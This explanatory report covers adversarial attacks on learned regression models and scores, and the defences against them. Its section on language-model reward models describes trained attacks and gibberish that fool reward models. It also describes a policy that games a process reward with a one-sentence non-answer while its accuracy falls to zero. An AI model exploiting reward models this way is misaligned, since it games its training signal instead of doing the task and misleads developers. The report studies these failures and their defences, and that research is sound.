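- an attacker who wants a high score maximises f(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- a designer maximises f(x) over all valid designs

The attacker keeps ε small enough that the true score hardly changes, so nearly all of the rise in the prediction is error. The designer wants the true score to rise, but the error rises with it.

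### Local steepness and poor extrapolation

An attack with a small budget stays close to a real input, so a limit on the network's slope also limits how much the prediction can change. A design search can move far beyond the training data. Suppose a field's yield rises by 1 tonne for each unit of fertiliser up to 3 units, then falls by 1 tonne for each further unit. The training data stop at 3 units, and the network has learned f(x) = x, which fits them perfectly. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, the same as the true function's, but at 6 units it predicts a yield of 6 tonnes when the true yield is zero.

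If a network is exactly right at a training input, its error at distance D from that input is at most D times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the true function. In the fertiliser example, the error within 0.1 units of the data cannot exceed 0.2 tonnes. At 3 units the limit is 6 tonnes, which is the error at the point the search finds.

Over-optimisation can exploit two weaknesses. One is local steepness, where a small change to an ordinary input causes a large error. The other is poor extrapolation, where the error appears far from the training data even if the network's slopes are gentle.

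### Image-quality scores

Image-quality networks predict how good a picture will look to people. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 that score a picture without comparing it to a perfect original. The nine attacks included single and repeated gradient steps and fixed patterns that raise the score of almost any picture. On a scale where unaltered pictures scored from 0 to 1, the average rise across all attacks ranged from 0.10 for MANIQA, the most robust network, to 2.59 for FPR, the least robust. Many of FPR's altered pictures therefore scored far above any unaltered one.

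These averages are a poor guide for anyone who plans to optimise a score. The fixed patterns tended to lower MANIQA's scores, which pulled down its average. The attack most like an optimiser, which takes repeated gradient steps, shifted MANIQA's scores upwards more than those of 11 other networks. CLIP-IQA's scores shifted least under that attack, although five networks had lower overall averages.

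Attacks that limit pixel changes keep the pictures close to real ones, so they reveal how steeply a learned score changes nearby. Antsiferova and colleagues measured the damage to the pictures with simple formulas that compare them with the originals, and did not ask viewers to rate them.

The same weakness matters when nobody intends to cheat. Some video encoders have a setting that tunes the compressed video to score highly on VMAF, a learned measure of video quality. Antsiferova and colleagues cite studies in which this tuning made videos look worse. They also cite work in which optimising LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look, made pictures brighter. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) adds that training image-enlarging software on such scores can produce visible artefacts. These changes are large enough to see, so they may involve poor extrapolation as well as steepness.

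Adding random noise to a picture and combining the resulting scores makes an attack harder, but the noise can hide the fine compression artefacts the network is supposed to judge. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) instead adds the noise to the features the network extracts from the picture. It reports that this suppresses the score gains from attacks and improves measured robustness by 69.9 per cent. The method also produces certificates, which a later section covers.

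### Designs chosen by a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that stands in for an expensive experiment or simulation. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where engineers have records of past designs but cannot test new ones during the search. Valid designs often occupy a thin region of the input space, and gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate soon leaves it.

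Their remedy, a conservative objective model, lowers the surrogate's predictions where the search is likely to go. Each training step has three parts:

1. Start from designs in the data and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate.
2. Treat the resulting designs as adversarial inputs.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce

½ · mean (f(x) − y)² + α · (mean f at the adversarial inputs − mean f at the training inputs)

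The first term fits the data. The second lowers predictions at the adversarial inputs and raises them at the training inputs, so that the surrogate does not predict low scores everywhere. If α is too small, the overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search cannot move away from the training data. The program adjusts α to keep the gap between the mean predictions at the two sets of inputs below a set limit. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions and with a large enough α, the average prediction at the inputs the search finds is no higher than their average true score, though the surrogate may still overestimate an individual design.

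They compared this method with plain gradient ascent on seven tasks. Each method produced 128 designs, which the researchers scored with the benchmark's true function. The table shows the median score on the four tasks with continuous inputs, averaged over eight trials.

| Design task | Inputs | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 86 | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
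| Body of the Ant robot | 60 | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 56 | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 5,126 | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

On the three robot tasks, the median design from plain ascent was much worse than the best design already in the data. The conservative model avoided most of this shortfall, but its own median design beat the best existing one only on the D'Kitty task, and only by 0.001. Its results look better if engineers can test all 128 of its designs, because the best of them beat the best existing design on every task.

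Conservatism made the results worse on the superconductor task, perhaps because it kept the search too close to the data. But the benchmark's "true" score for this task comes from a random forest, itself fitted to data, so neither method's designs are known to make better superconductors.

Averaging the predictions of several surrogates also helped, raising the normalised score of the best design over all seven tasks from 0.750 with a single ordinary surrogate to 0.852. A conservative model reached 0.985. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) has since applied the same limit on predictions to quantum models.

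Poor extrapolation probably explains most of the failures on the robot tasks. Plain ascent can do well for a carefully chosen number of steps, after which the true score falls. Stopping early would help, but the engineer cannot see the true score and so does not know when to stop. The surrogate's steepness may also contribute. The proof assumes that the surrogate is considerably steeper than the true function, but the experiments do not measure the slope of either. Trabucco and colleagues warn that smoothing the surrogate may not work when the true function is itself not smooth.

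### Attack steps as a search tool

Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, use adversarial attacks deliberately to speed up optimisation. Their method first tries a fast gradient sign step that moves the network's outputs in the desired direction. If the step does not improve the score enough, a slower search tests nearby points without using gradients. They compared this hybrid with attack steps alone and with two gradient-free searches on three problems:

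- finding a mixture of 100 images that a classifier scores like a chosen image
- changing a video-game map so that a different route becomes cheaper
- choosing the reaction time and heating power that produce the most biodiesel

The hybrid performed best overall on all three problems. Attack steps succeeded about half the time on the first problem and early in the second, but helped less as the search approached its best solution. On their own, attack steps stopped too early on the first two problems. PGD found improvements about as often as the fast gradient sign method, but took six times as long on the image problem.

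These results show that attack steps find high predictions quickly, but not that the predictions are correct. In the biodiesel problem, the network also scores the final answer, and nobody tested that answer in a reactor. A faster optimiser can also reach the network's errors faster. Bouchet and Vidal reduce this risk by limiting the reaction time to below 120 seconds and the power to below 12 watts, which keeps the search close to the training data. They also exclude negative concentrations, which the network occasionally predicts. These limits guard against extrapolation but not against steep errors inside the allowed range, and Bouchet and Vidal did not measure how much error the limits prevent.

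### Reward models for language models

A reward model is a network that reads a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred answer a to answer b, using the loss

−log σ(R(a) − R(b))

Here R is the score, and the sigmoid function σ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer a. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model so that answers with high scores become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers become less like the original model's. The penalty works like a soft perturbation budget, but it allows much larger changes than altering a few pixels.

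Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack three leading reward models. It tried to write answers that scored highly on the target model, R₁, but badly on a second one, R₂, by maximising

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ stayed above the average score of ordinary answers. They used values of λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counted heavily. In a test with smaller reward models, giving the two equal weight reduced the success rate from 93 to 16 per cent, because the attack then often found good answers that the models merely scored differently.

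An attack succeeded if the target reward model gave the higher score to the answer that judges thought was worse. Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method. The table compares the attack with synonym substitution and with ordinary reinforcement learning run for three times the optimal duration.

| Size of reward model (parameters) | Synonyms | Ordinary training for too long | Trained attack |
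|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The third column is the most relevant to over-optimisation without an attacker. Its rates are much lower than the attack's but far from negligible. The attack exposed different weaknesses in each model. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Most of these answers are unlike those that people normally compare, so their high scores mainly show that the models extrapolate poorly.

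AI judges were less reliable than people. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one AI judge counted 71 per cent of attacks as successful and another only 24 per cent, perhaps because the attacks also caused errors in the judges.

### Training reward models on their own failures

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attack's answers to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell.

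The remedy mostly improved stability. In the test with smaller reward models, peak answer quality during training rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Bukharin and colleagues tested the remedy on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on the three larger models they had attacked. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models rate highly.

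An alternative that needs less computation is to lower the reward when several reward models disagree. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the attack's answers but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures but not for ranking ordinary answers, and penalising it would mostly add noise to training. Earlier studies likewise found that averaging reward models slows over-optimisation without preventing it.

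### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a mathematics problem, instead of the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models from Skywork and one from Qwen. Rephrasing a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should, but inserting a false assumption lowered Skywork's average score by only 0.15. The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are less clear, because the paper's text describes Qwen as largely missing the mismatch, while its summary lists a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

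Tiwari and colleagues then used gradients to find 100 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. The table shows the effect of adding the same tokens to eight other solutions.

| Process reward model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
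| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack worked well on only one model, and eight solutions are a small sample. On that model, the region of high scores around the tokens was about twice as large as the region around random tokens. The error therefore extends beyond a narrow spike, so limiting steepness alone might not remove it.

Qwen's process reward model had appeared to resist the gradient attack, but reinforcement learning exploited it. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the process reward. With Qwen's model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This scored well because Qwen's model gives a solution the score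 of its worst step, and a solution that makes no claims has no wrong step. The gradient attack had therefore failed to find bad answers that receive high scores.

With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rephrasing. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. The other 57 per cent remained after rephrasing, but this does not mean that the reasoning improved.

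The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and may have been too weak to solve many of these problems under any reward. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without correct answers, but a stronger language model might have improved in both reward and accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues recommend, but did not test, training on altered solutions, checking final answers as well as steps, and combining reward models with different weaknesses.

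### Unreadable text with a high score

Bukharin and colleagues' attack produced mostly readable answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, dropped the restriction to readable text. Their attack replaces each token a language model writes with another according to a fixed rule, which turns the answer into gibberish. A reward model scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the score. The attack is black-box because it needs only the scores.

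They tested two replacement rules on two reward models, with eight answers to each of 100 questions.

| Text scored | Average reward, Llama-based model | Average reward, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Attack, first rule | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Attack, second rule | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 93 and 100 per cent of the attack's answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. The first rule's average on the Llama-based model is nearly double GPT-5's, but the ratio means little because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. The difference of 16 is more informative. If the developers trained the model with the usual loss, that gap corresponds to a predicted chance of only about one in 10 million that GPT-5's answer would be preferred.

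Random tokens score low, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text alone does not explain the failure. They are right, but the successful text is still very unlike normal training data. The reward model extrapolates badly on particular inputs, and the search finds them. Before training, only 1.1 per cent of answers under the second rule scored higher than GPT-5's on the Llama-based model.

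The learned reward may also have a steep region. When Zhang and colleagues cut the first rule's answers short, the average reward stayed below GPT-5's at lengths up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to over 30 at the full 2,048. They attribute the jump to length, but cutting an answer short also removes its ending, so the content of the last 256 tokens may matter.

The study does not show that ordinary training would lead a language model to produce gibberish. The attack scrambles the language model's output and switches off the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which would count heavily against such text. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on these examples, as Bukharin and colleagues did with readable ones, but have not tested this or any other defence. Developers could also reject text that an ordinary language model rates as extremely improbable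 before the reward model scores it. This filter would probably catch the gibberish, but not the fluent, incorrect solutions that the process reward models overrated.

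## Training methods that reduce sensitivity

Ordinary training does not limit how steeply a network's prediction changes with its input. The defences in this section add a limit, either by training on attacked inputs or by penalising or capping the network's slopes. They usually make attacks less damaging, but they cannot guarantee that no damaging attack remains, and some raise the error on clean inputs.

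### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training fits the network to the most damaging inputs within the perturbation budget instead of the original ones. For a network with weights θ and n training examples, it solves

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max (f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − yᵢ)², where each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

This is a min–max problem: the attacker chooses each δᵢ to raise the error, and training chooses the weights to lower it. Each training step has four parts:

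1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Attack each input, usually with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compare the predictions at the attacked inputs with the original recorded answers.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error.

The third part holds the true value fixed, which suits false reports but makes the model respond too little to real changes.

The training program has to repeat the attack after every weight update, because each update changes the worst perturbation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives timings for a small handwritten-digit classifier. One pass through the training data took 7.8 seconds with one-step attacks and 110.5 seconds with 40-step attacks, so each extra attack step added about 2.6 seconds.

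PGD does not always find the worst perturbation, so training minimises an underestimate of the worst error. A network can learn to withstand the training attack but remain vulnerable to others.

### The exact formula for linear regression

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, needs no attack during training, because a formula gives the worst error. After a perturbation δ, the error is

y − w·(x + δ) = (y − w·x) − w·δ

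The attacker controls only the last term, w·δ. The largest value it can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is called the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. Within a budget of ε, the attacker can therefore give w·δ any value from −ε‖w‖* to ε‖w‖*. The most damaging choice adds to whatever error the model already makes, so the largest squared error is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)²

This is the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an ℓ∞ budget and the length of w for an ℓ2 budget, as with a network's slopes.

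The two thermometer models from an earlier section illustrate the formula. Model A averages the two readings with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while Model B uses 10.5 and −9.5. The absolute weights add up to 1 for Model A and 20 for Model B. If both models are wrong by 0.05 degrees on a clean input and the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1 degrees, the worst errors are 0.15 degrees for Model A and 2.05 degrees for Model B. Model A therefore has a much lower loss than Model B in adversarial training, although their losses in ordinary training are nearly the same.

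Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use the formula to compare adversarial training with older methods that keep weights small. Multiplying out the square and averaging over the data gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖* × mean absolute error + ε²‖w‖*²

Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Lasso replaces the squares with absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Adversarial training resembles ridge regression when the perturbation is bounded in the ℓ2 norm, and lasso when it is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. Ribeiro and colleagues varied the strength of each method on records of 442 diabetes patients and found that lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost identical weights.

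One difference is that the middle term grows with the model's own error, so the penalty automatically gets stronger when the data are noisier. Lasso's usual accuracy guarantee requires λ to be proportional to the size of the noise, which is rarely known. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for adversarial training with a budget that does not depend on the noise.

The solution found by adversarial training can also change abruptly as the budget ε grows. With a single training example, whose input has length 1 and whose target is 1, the weights can be written as a times the input. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ rises. Adversarial training minimises |1 − a| + ε|a|. The best a is 1 while ε is below 1, which fits the example exactly, but it drops to 0 once ε exceeds 1, and the model then predicts 0 for every input.

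Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when a model has more weights than examples and can fit them all, adversarial training with any perturbation budget up to a certain threshold fits the data exactly, including the noise. A large enough budget sets every weight to zero. In their experiments, the best training budget did not always match the budget of the test attack.

Adversarial training of a linear model is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives a fast method for large regression problems that solves a series of ridge regressions.

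### Tests with networks and kernel models

For neural networks, the results depend heavily on the attack used in training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* compares several versions on predicting wine quality and the energy needs of buildings. The networks have two hidden layers of 16 neurons and learn a probability distribution for each weight. The defended networks in the table were trained on both clean and attacked inputs, and the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD⁺ is a variant of PGD that uses half of its 50 steps to increase the model's uncertainty instead of its error. The figures are root-mean-square errors.

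| Attacks used in training | Wine: clean | Wine: PGD | Wine: PGD⁺ | Energy: clean | Energy: PGD | Energy: PGD⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| One-step | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
| Mixture of several types | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| Produced by a second network | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |

One-step training more than halved the attacked error on wine, but the last two methods reduced it much further while barely raising clean error. The paper attributes this to the random variation in their attacks. However, the mixture also includes stronger attacks than the one-step method, and the regression tests include no network trained only on ordinary multi-step PGD, so they cannot separate the effect of randomness from that of attack strength.

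The wine results are weaker evidence for these defenses than the energy results. Wine scores in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 0.9, so a model that always predicted the average score would have about that error under any attack. The best defended network does no better, with an error of 0.90 when attacked. In the energy dataset, the standard deviation is about 10, and the defended networks' errors stay well below it.

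PGD also failed to find the worst perturbations. PGD⁺ raised the undefended network's error on the wine data to 22.47, compared with 15.19 for PGD, even though only half of its steps aimed to increase the error. A stronger attack might also raise the defended networks' errors further.

The same paper tests a defence that does not change how the network is trained. For each input, the program estimates which training inputs it might originally have been and averages the predictions for those. On the wine data, the better of two versions had an error of 1.11 both before and after the PGD attack, which is less accurate than always predicting the average score.

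Kernel regression, which predicts by comparing an input with the training examples, shows a clearer trade-off between clean and attacked error. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker change the model's internal features instead of its inputs. This again gives an exact formula for the worst error, and the limit on feature changes covers every input change up to a certain size. The table gives the paper's R² scores for predicting the age of abalone. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse.

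| Training method | Clean | ℓ2 attack of 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Attacked inputs (ℓ∞) | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Attacked features, budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Attacked features, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The small feature budget made the model much more robust with almost no increase in clean error. The larger budget improved the result under the ℓ∞ attack further, but its clean squared error was 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 43 per cent for ridge regression. Which budget is better depends on how often the model will face an attack of that size.

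Training on attacked inputs barely helped. The optimisation probably failed, rather than adversarial training itself, since the other rows show that much more robust kernel models exist. Ribeiro and colleagues also suspect that their feature version is easier to optimise.

Stopping training early is a defence that needs less computation. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) tracked a network trained on the Auto MPG data on cars' fuel economy. As the training error approached zero, the clean error rose slightly at most, while the attacked error rose much more. The attacked error was lowest considerably earlier in training than the clean error, so stopping when the clean error is lowest gives up some robustness. In the paper's theory, a model that fits every training example exactly can also become less robust to strong attacks when it is trained on more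 data.

### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty approximates adversarial training without running an attack. If ℓ is the squared error and the network is nearly linear within the budget, the worst perturbation raises ℓ by about ε‖∇ₓℓ‖*. Training can therefore minimise

ℓ + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖*

For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the error's partial derivatives with respect to the inputs. Updating the weights requires differentiating these derivatives again, which takes extra computation but avoids running an iterative attack.

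With squared error, this version of the penalty omits the linear formula's final term, the one in ε². The slope of the error is 2(f(x) − y) ∇f(x), so the penalty equals 2ε|f(x) − y| ‖∇f(x)‖*, which is only the formula's middle term. If a network's absolute slopes add up to 5 at some training input and the budget is 0.1, an attack can move the prediction by 0.5.

| Error before the attack | Squared error after the attack | Squared error plus penalty |
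|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2 |

The approximation is good when the clean error is large compared with the attack's effect, and useless when the network fits the example exactly. If a network has memorised its training data, the penalty is zero however steep the network is. Penalising the slopes of the prediction, ∇f(x), would fix this problem. Neither penalty detects a steep region that starts a short distance from the training point, such as the narrow ramp described earlier.

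A uniform penalty on slopes also discourages changes that the task requires. *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) instead concentrates the penalty on the direction in which the density of the training data changes fastest. Near a thin band of data, this direction points out of the band. In the thermometer example, the data lie along the line where both readings agree, so the direction is roughly (1, −1)/√2. Model B has a slope of 14 in that direction and Model A a slope of zero, but both respond equally when the two readings rise together.

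The full version of the method also penalises curvature. Kozyra and Reinert compared it with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, using a small network trained to reproduce a sine curve. The network trained with their method had lower error on the training range at every penalty strength they tried, and on a much wider range at three of four strengths. They did not attack the network, so this is evidence about extrapolation rather than adversarial robustness.

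### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation limits a network's slopes by constraining its weights. To aim for a Lipschitz constant of at most L in a network with m layers, the method keeps each layer's spectral norm (its largest singular value) at or below the m-th root of L. With three layers and a target of 8, each layer can amplify a change at most twofold. The product of the layer norms usually overstates the true constant, so the method can restrict a network more than the target requires.

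Gupta and colleagues trained their four tabular networks with and without spectral normalisation, then attacked them with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The table shows how far the attack moved the predictions on average.

| Quantity predicted | Ordinary training | Spectral normalisation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality | 0.12 | 0.017 | 86% |
| Age of abalone | 0.72 | 0.23 | 68% |
| Flight arrival time | 0.0118 | 0.0091 | 23% |
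| Power plant output | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 3% |

The effect may vary so much because the networks differ in size relative to their training data. The wine network has about 22,000 parameters and trained on about 1,300 wines, so it could memorise noise, which makes a network steep. The power-plant network has only 123 parameters for about 7,700 examples. Its slopes probably reflect how power output depends on conditions such as air temperature, so a limit could not reduce them much without distorting that relationship.

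Gupta and colleagues do not report the clean error of the normalised networks. This matters most for wine, where the reduction in output movement is largest, because a network that gave every wine the same score would reduce that movement by 100 per cent.

### A penalty with an allowance for real change

Nguyen and Raff suspect that adversarial examples are a symptom of numerical instability. In numerical computing, a calculation is unstable if a tiny change to its input causes a large change in its result. They hypothesize that training produces an unstable function even when a more stable one would fit the data.

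Nguyen and Raff want training to punish only output changes larger than those of the true function. Since the true function is unknown, they estimate the acceptable change from the data, as follows:

1. For each training example, find the nearest other training input.
2. Take the difference between the two recorded answers as the allowance.
3. Perturb the input in 100 random ways, up to a set multiple of the distance to that neighbour.
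4. Ignore every output change within the allowance, square the others, and average over all 100.

Training adds this average, multiplied by a strength λ, to the squared error. If a house sold for £410,000 and the most similar house in the data sold for £440,000, the allowance is £30,000. A random perturbation that changes the valuation by £29,000 then counts as zero in the average, while one that changes it by £31,000 counts as the full £31,000, not just the £1,000 above the allowance.

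The allowance is a noisy estimate. If one of two nearly identical houses was sold in a hurry, as in the earlier example, the method can permit a jump of £40,000 between them. If two quite different houses happened to sell for the same price, the method penalizes any change between them.

The penalty also measures the effect of random perturbations rather than the worst-case perturbation. By the √n rule, an attack on a nearly linear network with 384 inputs moves the output about 20 times as far as random noise of the same length. Random noise could therefore change the output by just under the allowance while an attack changed it by about 20 times the allowance. Sampling from a wider region than the attacker can reach partly compensates for this. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their average may miss regions that contain adversarial examples.

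### Results on six tasks

Nguyen and Raff tested the stability penalty on the six tasks described at the start of this report, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They compared it with a gradient penalty and with the pseudo-Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight than squared error does. Each network had a single hidden layer with as many neurons as inputs, and PGD took ten steps of 0.025. Each entry in the table shows the mean squared error on clean inputs, then on attacked inputs, both averaged over six training runs.

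| Quantity predicted | No defence | Pseudo-Huber | Gradient penalty | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 / 48.9 | 14.4 / 43.6 | 13.2 / 37.3 | 14.8 / 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 / 2,010 | 295 / 354 | 1,760 / 1,910 | 252 / 287 |
| Position of a CT slice | 94 / 522 | 96 / 545 | 102 / 376 | 145 / 321 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 / 0.322 | 0.066 / 0.287 | 0.072 / 0.157 | 0.062 / 0.251 |
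| Ship compressor decay | 0.00034 / 0.0173 | 0.00035 / 0.0144 | 0.00036 / 0.0142 | 0.00031 / 0.0118 |
| Ship turbine decay | 0.00014 / 0.0132 | 0.00013 / 0.0154 | 0.00015 / 0.0133 | 0.00016 / 0.0127 |

The stability penalty has the lowest attacked error on five of the six tasks, but the type of improvement varies. The clearest success is on Boston house prices, where the attacked error almost halved while the clean error stayed the same. In dollars, the typical attacked error fell from about $7,000 to $5,000.

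On the CT slices, the penalty lowered the error under attack by 39 per cent but raised the error on clean slices by 54 per cent, so a hospital that expects no attacks would get less accurate predictions with it.

Most of the sevenfold improvement on the murder data came from a better fit to clean data rather than from robustness. The error under attack fell by 1,723, and the drop in clean error accounts for 1,588 of that, or 92 per cent. The undefended network fitted the data poorly even without an attack. The pseudo-Huber loss also corrected most of this poor fit, which suggests that a few communities with very many murders had distorted it.

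The gradient penalty performed best on malware scores with a strength of 2.9, which is 29 times the attack budget and therefore far above the value the theory recommends. This result needs a further check because ten-step PGD did slightly less damage to that network than a single gradient step (0.157 compared with 0.169), although a multi-step attack should normally do at least as much. The network's output passes through a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends, so gradient masking may explain part of the apparent robustness.

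On the ship turbine, the difference between 0.0132 and 0.0127 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The compressor result is more convincing, but the attacked error is still 38 times the clean error.

Combining all three defences further reduced the error under attack on the CT slices, to 270. On the malware data, it nearly tripled the clean error, to 0.181, and the error under attack was 0.194, higher than with the gradient penalty alone.

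Nguyen and Raff chose the settings of each defence to minimise the error under PGD, the same attack they used for the final test. A defender rarely knows the attack in advance, so these results are probably optimistic. Nguyen and Raff also did not compare the penalty with adversarial training, which was already a leading defence for classifiers.

### Whether instability is the cause

The comparisons were also meant to rule out other explanations for the penalty's success, such as that it merely reduces the influence of outliers. If so, the pseudo-Huber loss, which also reduces their influence, should work about as well. It nearly does on the murder data, but it helps little with Boston house prices and slightly raises the error under attack on CT slices, so outliers cannot be the whole explanation.

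Any limit on the slopes might be enough, even without an allowance for real change. Nguyen and Raff take the gradient penalty's weaker results as evidence against this, but the two penalties differ in more than the allowance. The gradient penalty depends only on the slope at the training point and disappears when the fit is exact, while the stability penalty samples a whole region and remains even with an exact fit. Nguyen and Raff do not report running the stability penalty with the allowance set to zero, which would have isolated the allowance's effect.

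They then found that attacks tended to have larger effects on inputs with larger true values, though not on every task. The distance from an input to its nearest neighbour had no consistent relationship with the size of the effect, so sparse data did not seem to be the cause either. They conclude that numerical instability is the best current explanation.

Ruling out a few other explanations only weakly supports that conclusion. The experiments do not separate instability from the causes discussed earlier, such as memorised noise or random starting weights that survive training. Any of these would produce an unstable function, so the hypothesis describes the weakness more than explains it. The hypothesis has still been useful for designing defences. Yu and colleagues propose a different training loss that encourages similar predictions for similar inputs, and they also connect it to numerical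 stability.

### A game against false reports

Adversarial training is designed for an attacker who wants the largest possible error, but a homeowner wants a higher valuation. Benfield and colleagues model this as a game in which the surveyor first chooses the weights of a linear model. The owners see the model and alter their reports to bring its prediction as close as possible to their target. The surveyor anticipates this response when choosing the weights, so the game is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another.

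Several false reports may serve an owner equally well. The model assumes that the owner picks the one that causes the surveyor the largest error, which makes the game "pessimistic". The surveyor minimises

mean squared error on honest reports + mean squared error on false reports

with the true values as the reference in both terms. Cosine similarity limits how far a report can stray from the truth.

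Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 4,898 wines and 414 houses. They altered a tenth of the test examples, aiming to raise each prediction to two standard deviations above the true value. The method beat ordinary linear regression, but only when the imagined adversary was weak. On wine, the best result came from letting the adversary alter one training example, and on houses from letting it alter two, although 13 to 23 worked about as well. With more altered examples, the error rose until it roughly matched that of ordinary regression.

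They interpret this as a balance between preparing for attacks and overestimating them. The formula averages the two groups separately, so a single altered wine has as much weight as all the unaltered ones together. The best result on wine may therefore depend heavily on which wine the adversary received.

They also measured how much the adversary changed each feature in training. On the housing data, it changed the distance to the nearest station most, and they call this the most resilient feature because fooling the model required such a large change. The opposite reading is more plausible, because an efficient attack on a linear model most changes the features with the largest weights and hardly touches those the model barely uses. The surveyor therefore probably most needs to check the distance to the station.

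### Attacks designed against the defence

Benfield and colleagues prepared their test attacks using the weights of an initial model instead of the defended one, so the test did not let attackers adapt to the defended model. A valuation model trained to rely less on reported distances will rely more on other features, such as floor area. Lying about the distance then gains an owner little, but an owner who has studied the new model will lie about the floor area instead. The test should have allowed this, because the game assumes that owners respond to the model in use.

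The thermometer models show that testing with an old attack can be misleading. Raising both readings by 0.1 moves Model A's prediction by 0.1 degrees, yet Model A seems invulnerable when tested with the worst attack on Model B.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports error rates for an adversarially trained digit classifier under three attacks. The network misclassified 1.5 per cent of images when the attack came from an undefended network, 2.7 per cent when it came from a second model, and 5.1 per cent when it used the defended network's own gradients. Testing only with the first attack would have understated the error rate by a factor of more than three. The same logic applies to regression.

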